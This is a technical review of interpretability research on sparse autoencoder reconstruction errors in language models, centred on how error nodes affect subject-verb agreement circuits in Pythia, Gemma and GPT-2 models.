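| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 127–215 | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
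| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 5–160 | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 54–108 | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

The loss is the average negative log probability of the next token in ordinary text. The fourth column shows how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation at one site. The last column compares this rise with the rise from setting the activation to zero, which counts as 0% recovered.

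These percentages make the SAEs look better than they are. At layer 3 of the residual stream, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.58. That still counts as 95% recovered, because zeroing the residual stream would raise the loss by about 12. A rise of 0.58 means the probability of the correct next token falls to 56% of its former value (as a geometric average). This rise comes from a single SAE, whereas the circuits use one at every layer.

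Variance explained is a poor guide to how much an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss. Of all 19 SAEs, the layer-2 MLP SAE explains the most variance (99%) but recovers the least loss (88%). The layer-4 attention output SAE explains the least variance (83%), yet using its reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.01. In the residual stream, the two SAEs that explain the most variance (96%) are among those that raise the loss most.

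One reason is that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, including a version of Pythia-70M. Between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that early MLP layers write into a few coordinates at a few tokens. An SAE that reproduces this one direction gets most of the credit available, whatever it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

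unexplained share of the other variance ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and still missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

This allows a rough calculation for agreement. The two Gemma models had the lowest values of w among the ten, 0.70 and 0.78, so w for Pythia-70M must be above 0.78. Two of Marks and colleagues' middle-layer SAEs for this model leave 4% of the variance unexplained. If the formula holds for them, they miss at least 18% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Their SAEs were trained with a different objective and on different text, so the true figure may not be close to this.

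The circuit depends mainly on the variance outside the dominant direction. Massive activations are much the same whatever the sentence, so they largely cancel when one compares "the girl" with "the girls". The metric m depends on what differs between the two sentences, which can be very little. If the difference between singular and plural accounts for 1% of the variance at some site, an SAE that explains 96% of the variance can miss it completely. Variance explained is also an average over all tokens in ordinary text, most of which are not the subject of an upcoming verb.

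None of this proves that the Pythia SAEs miss grammatical number, and the annotated circuits include features for it. But the high percentages don't show that the error is unimportant for agreement. The circuits lose faithfulness without residual-stream errors, which suggests that the error matters.

### Whether better autoencoders shrink the error's share

In their 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues wrote that they "generally noticed" that circuits built with qualitatively better SAEs assigned a smaller proportion of the total effect to error nodes, and they suggested using that proportion as a measure of SAE quality. This pattern, if it holds, fits the view that the error is a remainder that shrinks as SAEs improve. But they gave no figures, and the remark is missing from the version published in 2025.

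Nobody seems to have tested it directly on agreement since, though a test would not be hard to set up. Gemma Scope has several SAEs for each site, which differ mainly in how many features are active per token, so one could keep the model and sentences fixed and check whether the error share falls as reconstruction improves. The number of nodes would be a poor measure, since it may well rise when a good SAE splits one error into many features. Measuring faithfulness without errors for each set of SAEs would also help, because the attribution share can count the same information at several layers.

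There is also reason to doubt that the error will shrink to zero. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, so that the SAE's features could represent the rest. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Their standard SAEs, with 64 active features, had left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* states that newer kinds of dictionary have produced more interpretable features but no progress in understanding the error, and suggests that the error may be irreducible.

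### Doing without error nodes in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* tries to avoid the problem by using fewer SAEs. It places only four on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and leaves out the error nodes. Later layers therefore receive only what the SAE features can express.

Fewer errors accumulate with fewer SAEs. If each reconstruction preserves 90% of the information about grammatical number that reaches it, 66% is left after four SAEs. After 17, roughly the number of residual-stream SAEs in the part of Gemma-2-2B that Marks and colleagues score, only 17% is left. Real errors may not compound at a constant rate, but this accumulation explains why error nodes are hard to remove when every layer has an SAE.

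In the Gemma 9B study, the researchers also changed how they choose the features. Thresholding scores each feature separately, so it can keep a feature but drop the later features it acts through. Say feature A scores 0.12 and affects the output only through two later features, B and C, which score 0.06 each. A threshold of 0.1 keeps A and drops B and C, so A can no longer affect the output. The researchers instead train a binary mask, a set of on-off switches for all the features at once. The switches can be partly on at first, and training gradually forces each one fully on or off. The training objective is to match the circuit's logit difference to the model's while keeping as few features as possible. Switching a feature off mean-ablates it.

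The agreement test used sentences such as "The carpenters that the dancers praise", where the next word should be "are". Learned masks gave somewhat more faithful circuits than integrated gradients with fewer features, though the two methods were closer on agreement than on the programming tasks in the same study. One agreement circuit had 55 nodes. The summary also mentions a circuit with fewer than 20 features and 95% faithfulness, but doesn't name its task. (Faithfulness here is the circuit's performance divided by the model's, with no mention of subtracting the empty circuit.)

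Since integrated gradients also did well on agreement, the masks can't be the main reason the circuits work without error nodes. The small number of SAEs may not be the whole reason either. Marks and colleagues saw a severe loss even though they score only the last two-thirds of a circuit, which in Pythia-70M means removing residual-stream errors at just four layers. Gemma 9B is a much larger model with different SAEs, and either difference might explain the better result. One commenter pointed out that the study did not compare different numbers or placements of SAEs.

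A mask trained to reproduce the right answer could in principle find features that can do the task but that the model doesn't use. To check this, the researchers took five random subsets of 14 nodes from the 55-node circuit and ablated each subset in both the circuit and the full model. The two mostly lost similar amounts of performance. Ablating all 55 nodes reduced the model's performance to chance. These results are encouraging, but random subsets are a lenient test, as the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues showed.

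The researchers also trained ten masks with different size penalties and found that the features in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. A reader who reused the code reported a mistake in how it computes the ablation averages, which adds random error to them. Nobody has said how much this changes the results.

The study's most striking use of a circuit involves a programming task. The model sees a Python dictionary that lists people's ages by name, then a request for one person's age. If the name is not a key in the dictionary, the correct next token is "Traceback", the start of Python's error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that respond to repeated tokens, apparently to decide whether the key exists. Because these features respond to any repetition, the researchers predicted that a name stored as a value instead of a key would fool the model.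 They reversed the dictionary so that the ages were the keys, and asked for "Ethan". The model assigned a probability of 66% to "1", the first digit of an age, and only 7.8% to "Traceback".

A successful prediction about the full model is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the full model still has everything that the SAEs leave out. But the prediction involving Ethan has another possible explanation. His age in the prompt was 18, so a model that looked up the pair backwards would also answer "1". The study reports no comparable prediction for agreement. One could look for sentences in which the agreement circuit should choose the wrong verb and check whether the full model does too.

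Leaving out the error nodes also has a drawback, which the researchers acknowledge. The four SAEs show which information is present at four points in the model, but not how the layers in between produce it. One commenter noted that, in the extreme case of a single SAE on the last layer, a circuit could recover the model's behaviour up to the reconstruction error and give almost no insight into how the model got there. So part of what was unreadable has moved from the error nodes into the layers between the SAEs. For agreement across a relative clause, those layers are probably where attention brings the subject's number to the verb.

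## The view that error nodes carry part of the agreement computation

The error nodes could also contribute to the agreement computation. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (2025), a post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and two colleagues closely examined the error nodes in one agreement circuit. They suspect that these nodes hold unfinished features, which the model completes a few layers later. They call their results preliminary and partial, and wrote the post mainly for people working on the same problem. No other study seems to examine an agreement circuit's error nodes in as much detail.

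They used Gemma-2-2B, the Gemma Scope SAEs and openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residual-stream errors did the most damage here too, so they focused on those. In their main experiments they kept only sentences on which the model strongly favours the correct verb, because near-ties produced extreme faithfulness scores.

### A chain of errors at the last token

Kutsyk and colleagues began with the circuit diagram that Marks and colleagues published for this task. It has 223 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the effect. The highest-scoring error nodes are at the last token, "hate", and most of the other important ones are at "that".

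At "hate", the errors of successive layers form a chain, and until layer 17 each error mostly influences the next error rather than the features. (Gemma's layers run from 0 to 25.) The layer 17 error has the highest score in the chain and feeds directly into a layer 18 feature labelled "plural subject", the most important feature up to that point. After layer 18 the errors' scores fall sharply, and this chain no longer influences any features.

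In the readable part of the circuit, features detect the subject's number at the subject, and attention later moves it to the last token. Kutsyk and colleagues place that move at layer 16 and conclude that the last token can make little use of the number before then. But the two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject noun, so if an error node at "hate" has different values in them, attention must have brought that difference from the noun. An error with the same value in both would have a score of zero. So where the chain has non-zero scores before layer 16, some information about the subject has already arrived, at least partly in a form that the SAEs miss.

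The SAEs capture some of the information about the subject. Marks and colleagues also found "noun phrase number trackers", features that stay active from the subject to the end of its phrase. These appear in the residual stream between layers 11 and 18, so readable and unreadable information about the subject seem to coexist there.

In the diagram, the most important feature at layer 19 has a very strong edge to the error at layer 20, yet that error has a low score and no influence on later features. This can happen because a node's score is roughly the sum of its incoming edge weights, some of which can be negative. If the feature contributes 0.30 and everything else contributes −0.28, the error's score is 0.02. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that such late errors are a kind of leftover from the important features, so that errors feed into features before layer 18 and the direction reverses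 after it.

### Features that take several layers to form

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers at Anthropic extended this idea to layers and called it cross-layer superposition. If a model has more layers than a computation needs, it could split one step between the MLPs of several layers, each of which adds its part to the residual stream.

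Kutsyk and colleagues proposed that the plural-subject feature forms in this way and that the errors before layer 18 contain unfinished versions of it. They deliberately began with a narrow hypothesis, that nearly all the errors matter only as intermediate steps in computing the important features from layer 18 on.

A small example shows how an SAE could miss such steps. Three successive layers write (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to the residual stream. The finished feature has the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. Each layer's SAE contains this direction, but sets the activation to zero if the stream's projection onto it is below 1.5.

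| After | Residual stream | Extent along the feature | SAE activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Layer 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.73 | (0, 0, 0) |

The error grows until the feature becomes active, then disappears. A circuit diagram of this model would look much like the one for Gemma, with a chain of error nodes, a strong edge from the last one to the feature, and little error after that.

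The hypothesis needs to explain why the SAEs didn't also learn (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) as features. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps are internal working values, not properties of the text. This doesn't seem enough, because in the example the unfinished vectors occur exactly as often as the finished one. A better reason may be that the unfinished vectors are shorter. Representing (1, 0, 0) removes only a third as much squared error as representing (1, 1, 1), which may not justify an extra active feature. The team calls this part of the hypothesis speculative and says its members don't entirely agree on it.

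Some earlier evidence came from research that wasn't about subject-verb agreement. The Anthropic researchers had trained a dictionary on many layers at once and found that many features gain strength gradually from layer to layer. They pointed out that one layer could also form a feature completely and the next merely amplify it, and they thought circuit analysis might show which explanation was right. A subject-verb agreement circuit could be used to test this.

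### Ablating the errors and restoring the features

The narrow hypothesis is that the errors matter only because they help to form the plural-subject feature. If so, ablating them and putting that one feature back by hand should restore the model's performance.

Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in layers 0 to 23, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They left out layers 24 and 25 because they expected the features there to be complete already. They then set the features with the highest attribution scores in each layer to their values from an unablated run on the same sentence, varying the number of features and the range of layers.

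| Features restored at the last token | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Plural-subject feature at layer 18 | No visible gain |
| Top 25 at layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| Top 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75–0.9 |
| Top 3 at each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

(Some of these runs also restored features at layers 16 and 17, which made little difference by themselves.)

Contrary to the prediction, restoring the plural-subject feature had no effect. But restoring up to 50 features at layers 18 and 19 recovered 70% to 90% of what the ablation had removed. Kutsyk and colleagues concluded that several features probably form across layers, some of them at layer 19. The result was similar when they also ablated the errors at "that" and restored attention and MLP features as well as residual-stream features.

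Restoring as few as three features in layer 21 was enough for a full recovery. This was not strictly necessary, because restoring enough features from layers 19 and 20 worked nearly as well.

### Why restoration does not prove the hypothesis

Suppose the error at layer 17 contains a complete, ordinary feature for plural subjects that the SAE at layer 17 lacks but the SAE at layer 18 has. Ablating the errors would destroy agreement, and restoring the features at layer 18 would bring it back, as cross-layer superposition also predicts.

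Restoring features at layer 21 shows even less about the earlier errors. It puts the answer directly into the residual stream, where the remaining layers can use it regardless of how the model computed it. A full recovery shows that a few interpretable features are enough for those layers to produce the correct verb form.

Readable features at layers 16 and 17 can't replace the errors, but those at layers 18 and 19 very nearly can. The information that the verb depends on thus seems to become readable around layer 18, and before that the model apparently needs something in the errors. This counts against the idea that the errors are a minor remainder, although better SAEs might have captured their content.

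Kutsyk and colleagues raise another possibility, that the early errors also affect the output through a second path that bypasses the restored features. Such a path could account for the 10% to 25% of the effect still missing after restoring layers 18 and 19. The full recovery with layer 21 shows that the model does not need a path through the ablated errors, but it might still use one when nothing is ablated.

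### Which errors to ablate

Kutsyk and colleagues tested whether ablating the errors at layers 19 to 23 removes part of what the experiment restores at layer 18. They varied how far up the ablation went, always restoring 25 features per layer. Faithfulness was lower when they did not ablate those later errors. This may be because the model recomputes those errors from activity that the earlier ablations have already damaged, so they don't return to their normal values and can pass the damage on.

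Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 helped noticeably only when the error at layer 18 and all later errors were free to vary. Some of the information in those features may therefore need the layer-18 error to reach the output. If so, errors both prepare the first readable features and carry forward information that was readable a layer or two earlier.

The full recovery also depends on keeping the error at layer 25, the last layer. When the researchers ablated it too, no choice of restored features made up for the loss. Whatever the last SAE misses feeds directly into the output calculation, and there are no later features to replace it. Yet ablating the errors at layers 22 to 25 in an otherwise intact model had very little effect, so the last error seems to matter mainly when the earlier ones are gone. The hypothesis that errors are steps towards the features of layers 18 and 19 doesn't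 explain this.

The error at layer 24 is the only error node in the circuit with a negative effect, in the convention that gives helpful nodes positive scores. Swapping in its counterfactual value makes the model more confident of the correct verb, so on balance the node works slightly against that verb. But two features have very strong positive edges into it. The node also becomes useful once the other errors are removed, when ablating it too lowers faithfulness considerably unless the restored features include those at layer 21. Kutsyk and colleagues conclude that the last two errors may have quite different roles from the rest, and that their hypothesis can at best explain most, but not all, of the errors' function.

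### Zero ablation

When Kutsyk and colleagues restored features at layer 18 and above, zero ablation did less harm than mean ablation. They had expected the opposite, because zero ablation pushes the model further from its normal activity. With 100 features per layer from layers 16 to 19, faithfulness returned to 1.

When the researchers ablated errors without restoring anything, zero ablation did more harm than the other method, as they had expected. For features with comparable scores, the two methods differed little. Only zero ablation removes what the errors have in common across sentences, so the researchers took these results as rough evidence that the errors contain a good deal of information about the task in general, such as the structure these sentences share.

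The two results can be reconciled if the constant part of the errors helps the model compute its later features. Removing it would then hurt when the model has to compute those features itself. Once an experimenter supplies them, the constant part is no longer needed and might even interfere. This is only a guess, and Kutsyk and colleagues offer no explanation. One could test it by holding the restored features fixed and varying only the constant part of the errors.

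### Which layers matter

To find the errors that matter most, Kutsyk and colleagues moved a window of four layers up the model, mean-ablating the last-token errors inside it and restoring nothing. Faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 for windows before layer 10. It fell when layer 14 entered the window, was lowest for the window covering layers 14 to 17, and rose when layer 17 left. Ablating errors in windows that began at layer 18 or later made almost no difference, though other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

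Ablating the errors across eight layers, from 11 to 18, did much more damage, reducing faithfulness to about 0.3, the largest drop for any window of that size. When the researchers instead started at layer 0 and kept adding layers, faithfulness declined gradually, except for a sharp drop at layer 18, and reached zero only after the range extended to the late layers.

Gemma can evidently recover some of the information after the error is ablated over a short window of layers. In the earlier example of a number that sits unchanged in the residual stream, ablating the error at a single layer would destroy all of the information. In Gemma, attention may copy it again from earlier tokens, or readable features at the last token may still hold part of it. The effect of the window's length is consistent with a feature that several layers build together, but also with several mechanisms that work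 in parallel.

Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated features in the same windows for comparison. In each layer they chose the highest-scoring feature, the top 10, or a feature or group of features whose score just exceeded that of the error. With four-layer windows in the early and middle layers, faithfulness stayed above 0.7 whether they ablated errors or features. With eight-layer windows, ablating errors reduced faithfulness far more than ablating features, even the top 10, whose combined score is higher than the error's. The attribution scores of single error nodes therefore seem to understate their combined effect across many consecutive layers.

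However, the comparison is unfair because mean-ablating ten features changes ten numbers per layer, while mean-ablating the error changes 2,304. The researchers admit that their comparison may be flawed and that the results are noisy. A proper test would compare the real errors with errors made up of known features, but nobody has errors of that kind.

The pattern reverses in the late layers, where ablating features destroys agreement and ablating errors has little effect. Kutsyk and colleagues think this makes a separate path through the errors somewhat less likely.

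### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. Kutsyk and colleagues find this explanation odd because the errors at the last token consistently connect to one another and not to the features around them. The errors seem to share the same content. If so, about 12 SAEs in a row would have failed to learn it, even though agreement is one of the most common patterns in English.

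This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 12 neighbouring SAEs are not independent. The residual stream changes only a little from one layer to the next, and the SAEs share a training method, so if one misses a direction, the next one is likely to miss it too. The fact that agreement is common adds little support, because the difference between singular and plural may be too small for an SAE's training to reward. One would also expect the chain if the residual stream simply carries forward whatever each SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers note that if an error contains many features, a single influential one is enough to produce a strong edge.

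The missing-feature explanation and cross-layer superposition make different predictions about the direction of the difference between singular and plural in the SAE errors. If the SAEs keep missing one complete feature, the direction should stay much the same in every error along the chain. If layers add new parts to the feature, the direction should turn, as in the small example above, where (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. The shifting number dimension in Pythia-1b favours gradual construction, but that finding concerned a different model and the whole activation instead of the SAE errors. The same measurement would be straightforward on Gemma's errors, but the direction could also turn because several missing features become active one after another.

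Kutsyk and colleagues consider it a little more likely that the errors contain near-duplicates of the readable mechanism. Training may first produce a crude way of tracking the subject and later a better one that largely replaces it. If the crude version does no harm, the model might keep using it. The SAEs would then represent the main mechanism and leave the older one in the error. But the researchers object that ablating the errors lowers faithfulness to 0.13, which is too large a drop if the readable features could do the job alone.

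All three explanations take for granted that ablating an error removes information, and not merely that it distorts the activity that later layers receive.

### Probing the errors

Hua also tested whether the errors contain logical combinations of simple properties, such as "exactly one of these two things is true". A model may compute many of these combinations and store each along its own direction. They would be weak and rare, so an SAE might leave them in the error.

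He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on vectors from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. The text consisted of statements by Alice or Bob that a city is or is not in some country. The probes classified whether Alice was speaking, whether the statement contained "not", whether it was true, and, for each pair of these properties, whether exactly one held. They classified the combinations more accurately from the error than from the SAE's reconstruction. But the same was true of the simple properties, which the idea doesn't predict.

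The advantage probably came from how Hua fitted the probes. His first method, a general-purpose optimiser with default settings, is sensitive to vector length, and the errors are only about half as long as the reconstructions. When he switched to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, on a wider collection of datasets, accuracy rose everywhere and the errors lost their advantage. The full residual stream now gave the best results, as expected, since it includes both the reconstruction and the error. Hua also tried to steer the model's classification of statements as true or false, and a direction learned from the errors worked less well.

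A probe for the subject's number in the agreement circuit's errors would be more relevant here, but the post doesn't report one. A probe trained on the last-token errors at layers 11 to 17 could show whether singular and plural are distinguishable there for nouns outside its training data. The restoration experiment could then show whether the direction the probe finds, in the error's 2,304-dimensional space, is the one agreement depends on.

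### Attempts with crosscoders

To test cross-layer superposition more directly, Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE with one set of features for several layers. It combines the activations x₁, x₂, … of those layers into a single list of feature activations f, and reconstructs every layer from it:

f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b), x̂ᵢ = Dᵢf + bᵢ.

The function σ sets all but the largest activations to zero. Each layer i has its own encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ, so a feature can point in a different direction at each layer. If the plural-subject feature is prominent at layer 18, the crosscoder should learn it, and the decoders for earlier layers should then learn the partly formed versions of the feature that separate SAEs leave in their reconstruction error.

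The training didn't work well. Many features never became active, and the reconstructions stayed worse than the researchers had hoped. For future work, they propose starting with a crosscoder for layers 11 to 19 of Gemma-2-2B and looking for features that match the important SAE features and are strongest at layers 18 and 19. A feature's strength at a layer is the length of its decoder vector there. If those strengths rise through the earlier layers in step with the error nodes' scores, that would be evidence for the hypothesis. One could then restore only these features and test whether they repair the damage better than the top 25 SAE features do.

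As the researchers mention, this test is limited because decoder lengths are fixed after training. The model might form the plural-subject feature in one layer for some sentences and over four layers for others, but the crosscoder would assign the same proportions to both. The researchers planned to address this by refitting the feature activations separately at each layer.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, later trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of several models. In Gemma-2-2B, these explained 78% of the variance, compared with 87% for SAEs trained on one layer at a time. A standard crosscoder may well leave more of the activity in the error than single-layer SAEs do, so poor settings may not fully explain the difficulty that Kutsyk and colleagues had.

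Demou and colleagues also compared two ways of counting how many layers a feature spans. The first adds up the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors across layers and divides by the largest. The second removes one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input, measures how much the feature's activation changes each time, and divides the sum of the changes by the largest. Both give 1 for a feature confined to one layer and 8 for one spread evenly over all the layers. For a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 by decoder length but only about 2 by the effect on activation.

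The decoder lengths are nearly equal at every layer, so they can hardly track error scores that peak at layer 17 and then fall sharply. The two measures don't have to agree, because one layer can be enough to detect a feature that is present in all eight. But a spread of decoder lengths is so common that we could learn little from it about how the model forms the plural-subject feature in particular.

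The modified crosscoders that Demou and colleagues propose do better. They tie the layers' encoders and decoders together mathematically and hide random layers from the encoder during training. Explained variance rises to 86% for Gemma-2-2B, and the number of layers a feature depends on roughly doubles in Pythia-410M. These crosscoders would make the proposed experiment more practical, but hiding layers favors features that draw on several of them. If a plural-subject feature drew on several layers, that would be partly a result of the training method.

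Nobody seems to have tried this on agreement yet. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to study linguistic features, but it compares versions of a model saved at different points in training, not layers of the same model.

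## The view that removing the error damages the model by distortion

Ablating an error node can harm a model even if the node contains no information about grammatical number. In training, the later layers received only activations that the earlier layers produced. The reconstruction without its error is usually a vector that the model never produces, so the later layers may not respond to it sensibly. Marks and colleagues found that circuits lost most of their faithfulness without the residual-stream errors. On this view, that loss is damage from an abnormal input and is weak evidence of where the agreement information is.

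Mean ablation reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose one coordinate of an activation encodes the subject's grammatical number and another identifies the noun, with a value of 3 for "girl" and "girls" and −3 for "manager" and "managers". The SAE reproduces the number coordinate exactly but reconstructs the noun coordinate as 1.5 or −1.5, leaving an error of 1.5 or −1.5. If both nouns are equally common, the average error is zero, so mean ablation leaves the noun coordinate at 1.5 or −1.5, values that never occur in the intact model. If a later layer can use the number only when the noun coordinate is near 3 or −3, agreement fails, even though a readable feature still encodes the number and the error contained no information about it.

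### Random changes of the same size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than their size would suggest. He replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, over two million tokens. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was. He measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more.

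The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, but only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much for SAEs on attention outputs. Gurnee ruled out the explanation that the reconstructions are too short. The gap also did not come only from errors building up over many tokens, because the ratio stayed above two in nearly every case when he changed a single token. The excess varied widely, from reconstructions that did no more harm than a typical random point to others that did far more.

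So the direction of the error matters as well as its length. That alone doesn't favour the distortion view, since a change in that direction could do harm by removing something the model needs.

A random direction is also an easy baseline to exceed. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and real activations vary much more along some of them than along others. Suppose the output responded to only a third of these dimensions. On average, two-thirds of a random change's squared length would then have no effect on the output. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so an error lying entirely within the sensitive third would do three times the damage of a random change of the same length. This ratio is in the middle of Gurnee's range, and it would arise even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.

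Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer comparison than an earlier method, which moved each activation towards another. That method also subtracts part of the original activation, which proved unusually damaging. Instead, they took the difference between two unrelated activations and moved the original along that direction. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features. They used both real activations and random ones with the same mean and covariance.

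They reproduced Gurnee's result with his baseline. With their own baseline, most of the gap disappeared, and at layer 6 the reconstructions and the new baseline had nearly the same effect. Other layers varied considerably, and they don't explain why. SAE errors therefore don't seem abnormal in general, though they may be at some layers.

This result doesn't refute the distortion view, though it sometimes reassures people who use SAEs. If a change in an unrelated natural direction does as much damage as removing the error, we can't conclude from the damage alone that the error held anything relevant to the prediction. The damage is also substantial. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that reconstruction errors can make a model as bad as one trained with 10% of the compute.

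Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs' reconstructions usually lie far from the original activations but change the predictions little. A vector can evidently be unusual without disrupting later layers, at least if the SAE that produced it was trained to preserve the output. When they pushed activations further along these error directions, the damage stayed low at first and then rose abruptly.

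Slightly changing a real GPT-2 activation hardly affects the output, so each activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations made from SAE features don't have these plateaus, even when they match some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. This is some evidence that a sum of features can be an abnormal input. But these artificial activations weren't reconstructions of real ones, and reconstructions may be closer to normal.

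### Splitting the error in two

If distortion and missing content both contribute to the damage, it would help to separate them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a way to start. They predict the error from the activation with a linear regression,

ε = Bx + n,

where B is a fitted matrix (they also fit a constant). The product Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error, and n is the remainder.

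A single direction illustrates the reason for this split. Let t be how far the activation extends along it. If the SAE has no feature for that direction, the error is t, a linear function of the activation. If the SAE has the feature but subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero, the error is t below 0.5 and a constant 0.5 above it. No linear function of t fits this error, so n contains part of it.

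Engels and colleagues applied this to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted B on 150,000 activations from ordinary text and tested it on 97,000 others. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically for about half. The share was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. A linear function of the activation also explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error.

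They suggest that an error has three sources:

- features that the SAE hasn't learned
- dense activity that no short list of features can represent
- mistakes that the SAE itself introduces when it estimates the features it does have.

They hypothesize that the predictable part of the error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense activity, and the remainder mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE. To check whether the regression could separate these, they built artificial activations out of SAE features and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense activity correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions. The method didn't work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

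The predictable part of the error and the remainder differ modestly. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, using errors from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. If the remainder were nothing but mistakes, one might expect an SAE to do much worse on it.

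The most relevant result for the distortion view comes from adding only one part of the error back to the reconstruction. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, adding back either part lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the predictable part. So if the remainder does consist of introduced mistakes, those mistakes harm the model about as much, for their size, as missing features do. Removing an error could then damage the model without removing any content.

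Engels and colleagues also kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best feature activations. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the remainder. If the remainder came mainly from the encoder's poor estimates, a better encoder should have reduced it. They suggest that the search fixes only easy errors, such as underestimated activations. Another possibility is that the remainder includes structure in the model that a sparse sum can't represent.

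Larger dictionaries didn't help much either. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, if the number of active features was fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total unexplained share of the variance for one Gemma 2 9B layer, where d is the number of features in the dictionary:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317).

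This gives 31% for 16,384 features, 22% for about a million, and 18.6% for an infinite dictionary. As the survey notes, the last figure is an extrapolation from one kind of SAE and not a proven limit.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a follow-up, narrowed the training text instead of enlarging the dictionary. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, trained on clinical text, left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the predictable part contains features an SAE could learn. An SAE trained on sentences with relative clauses might similarly learn agreement features that Gemma Scope's SAEs leave in the error.

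### Very large activations

Distortion can also come from ablating features. Delisle and Tan traced the single direction that dominates many models' middle layers to massive activations, and also examined how SAEs represent it. They trained several SAEs on each of ten models, changing only the random starting point, and compared the features that harmed the model most when set to zero.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most harmful features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This is strange, because the features that matter most to the model should be the easiest to find again. According to Delisle and Tan, many of these features are arbitrary pieces of the dominant direction. Each piece also points partly in other directions, and these unwanted parts cancel when all the pieces are active. Zeroing one piece leaves the others' unwanted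 parts uncancelled.

To test this, they removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did on average 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The damage therefore didn't come from losing the dominant direction, though we would expect it to if ablation mainly broke the cancellation.

Delisle and Tan then used subject-verb agreement to test whether the features that rank highest by ablation damage are useful for controlling the model. They chose five of the top 50 and gave them the values from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. The intervention succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are" with these values, but not with values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed.

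| Model | Original ranking | Without features along the dominant direction | SAE trained without that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

In these models, the features whose removal did the most general damage did not control the verb. A large loss after ablation is therefore not enough to show that a component carries grammatical number. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the success rate was 64% to 65% with every method. The dominant direction is weaker in that model, and the most damaging features were largely the same in every SAE.

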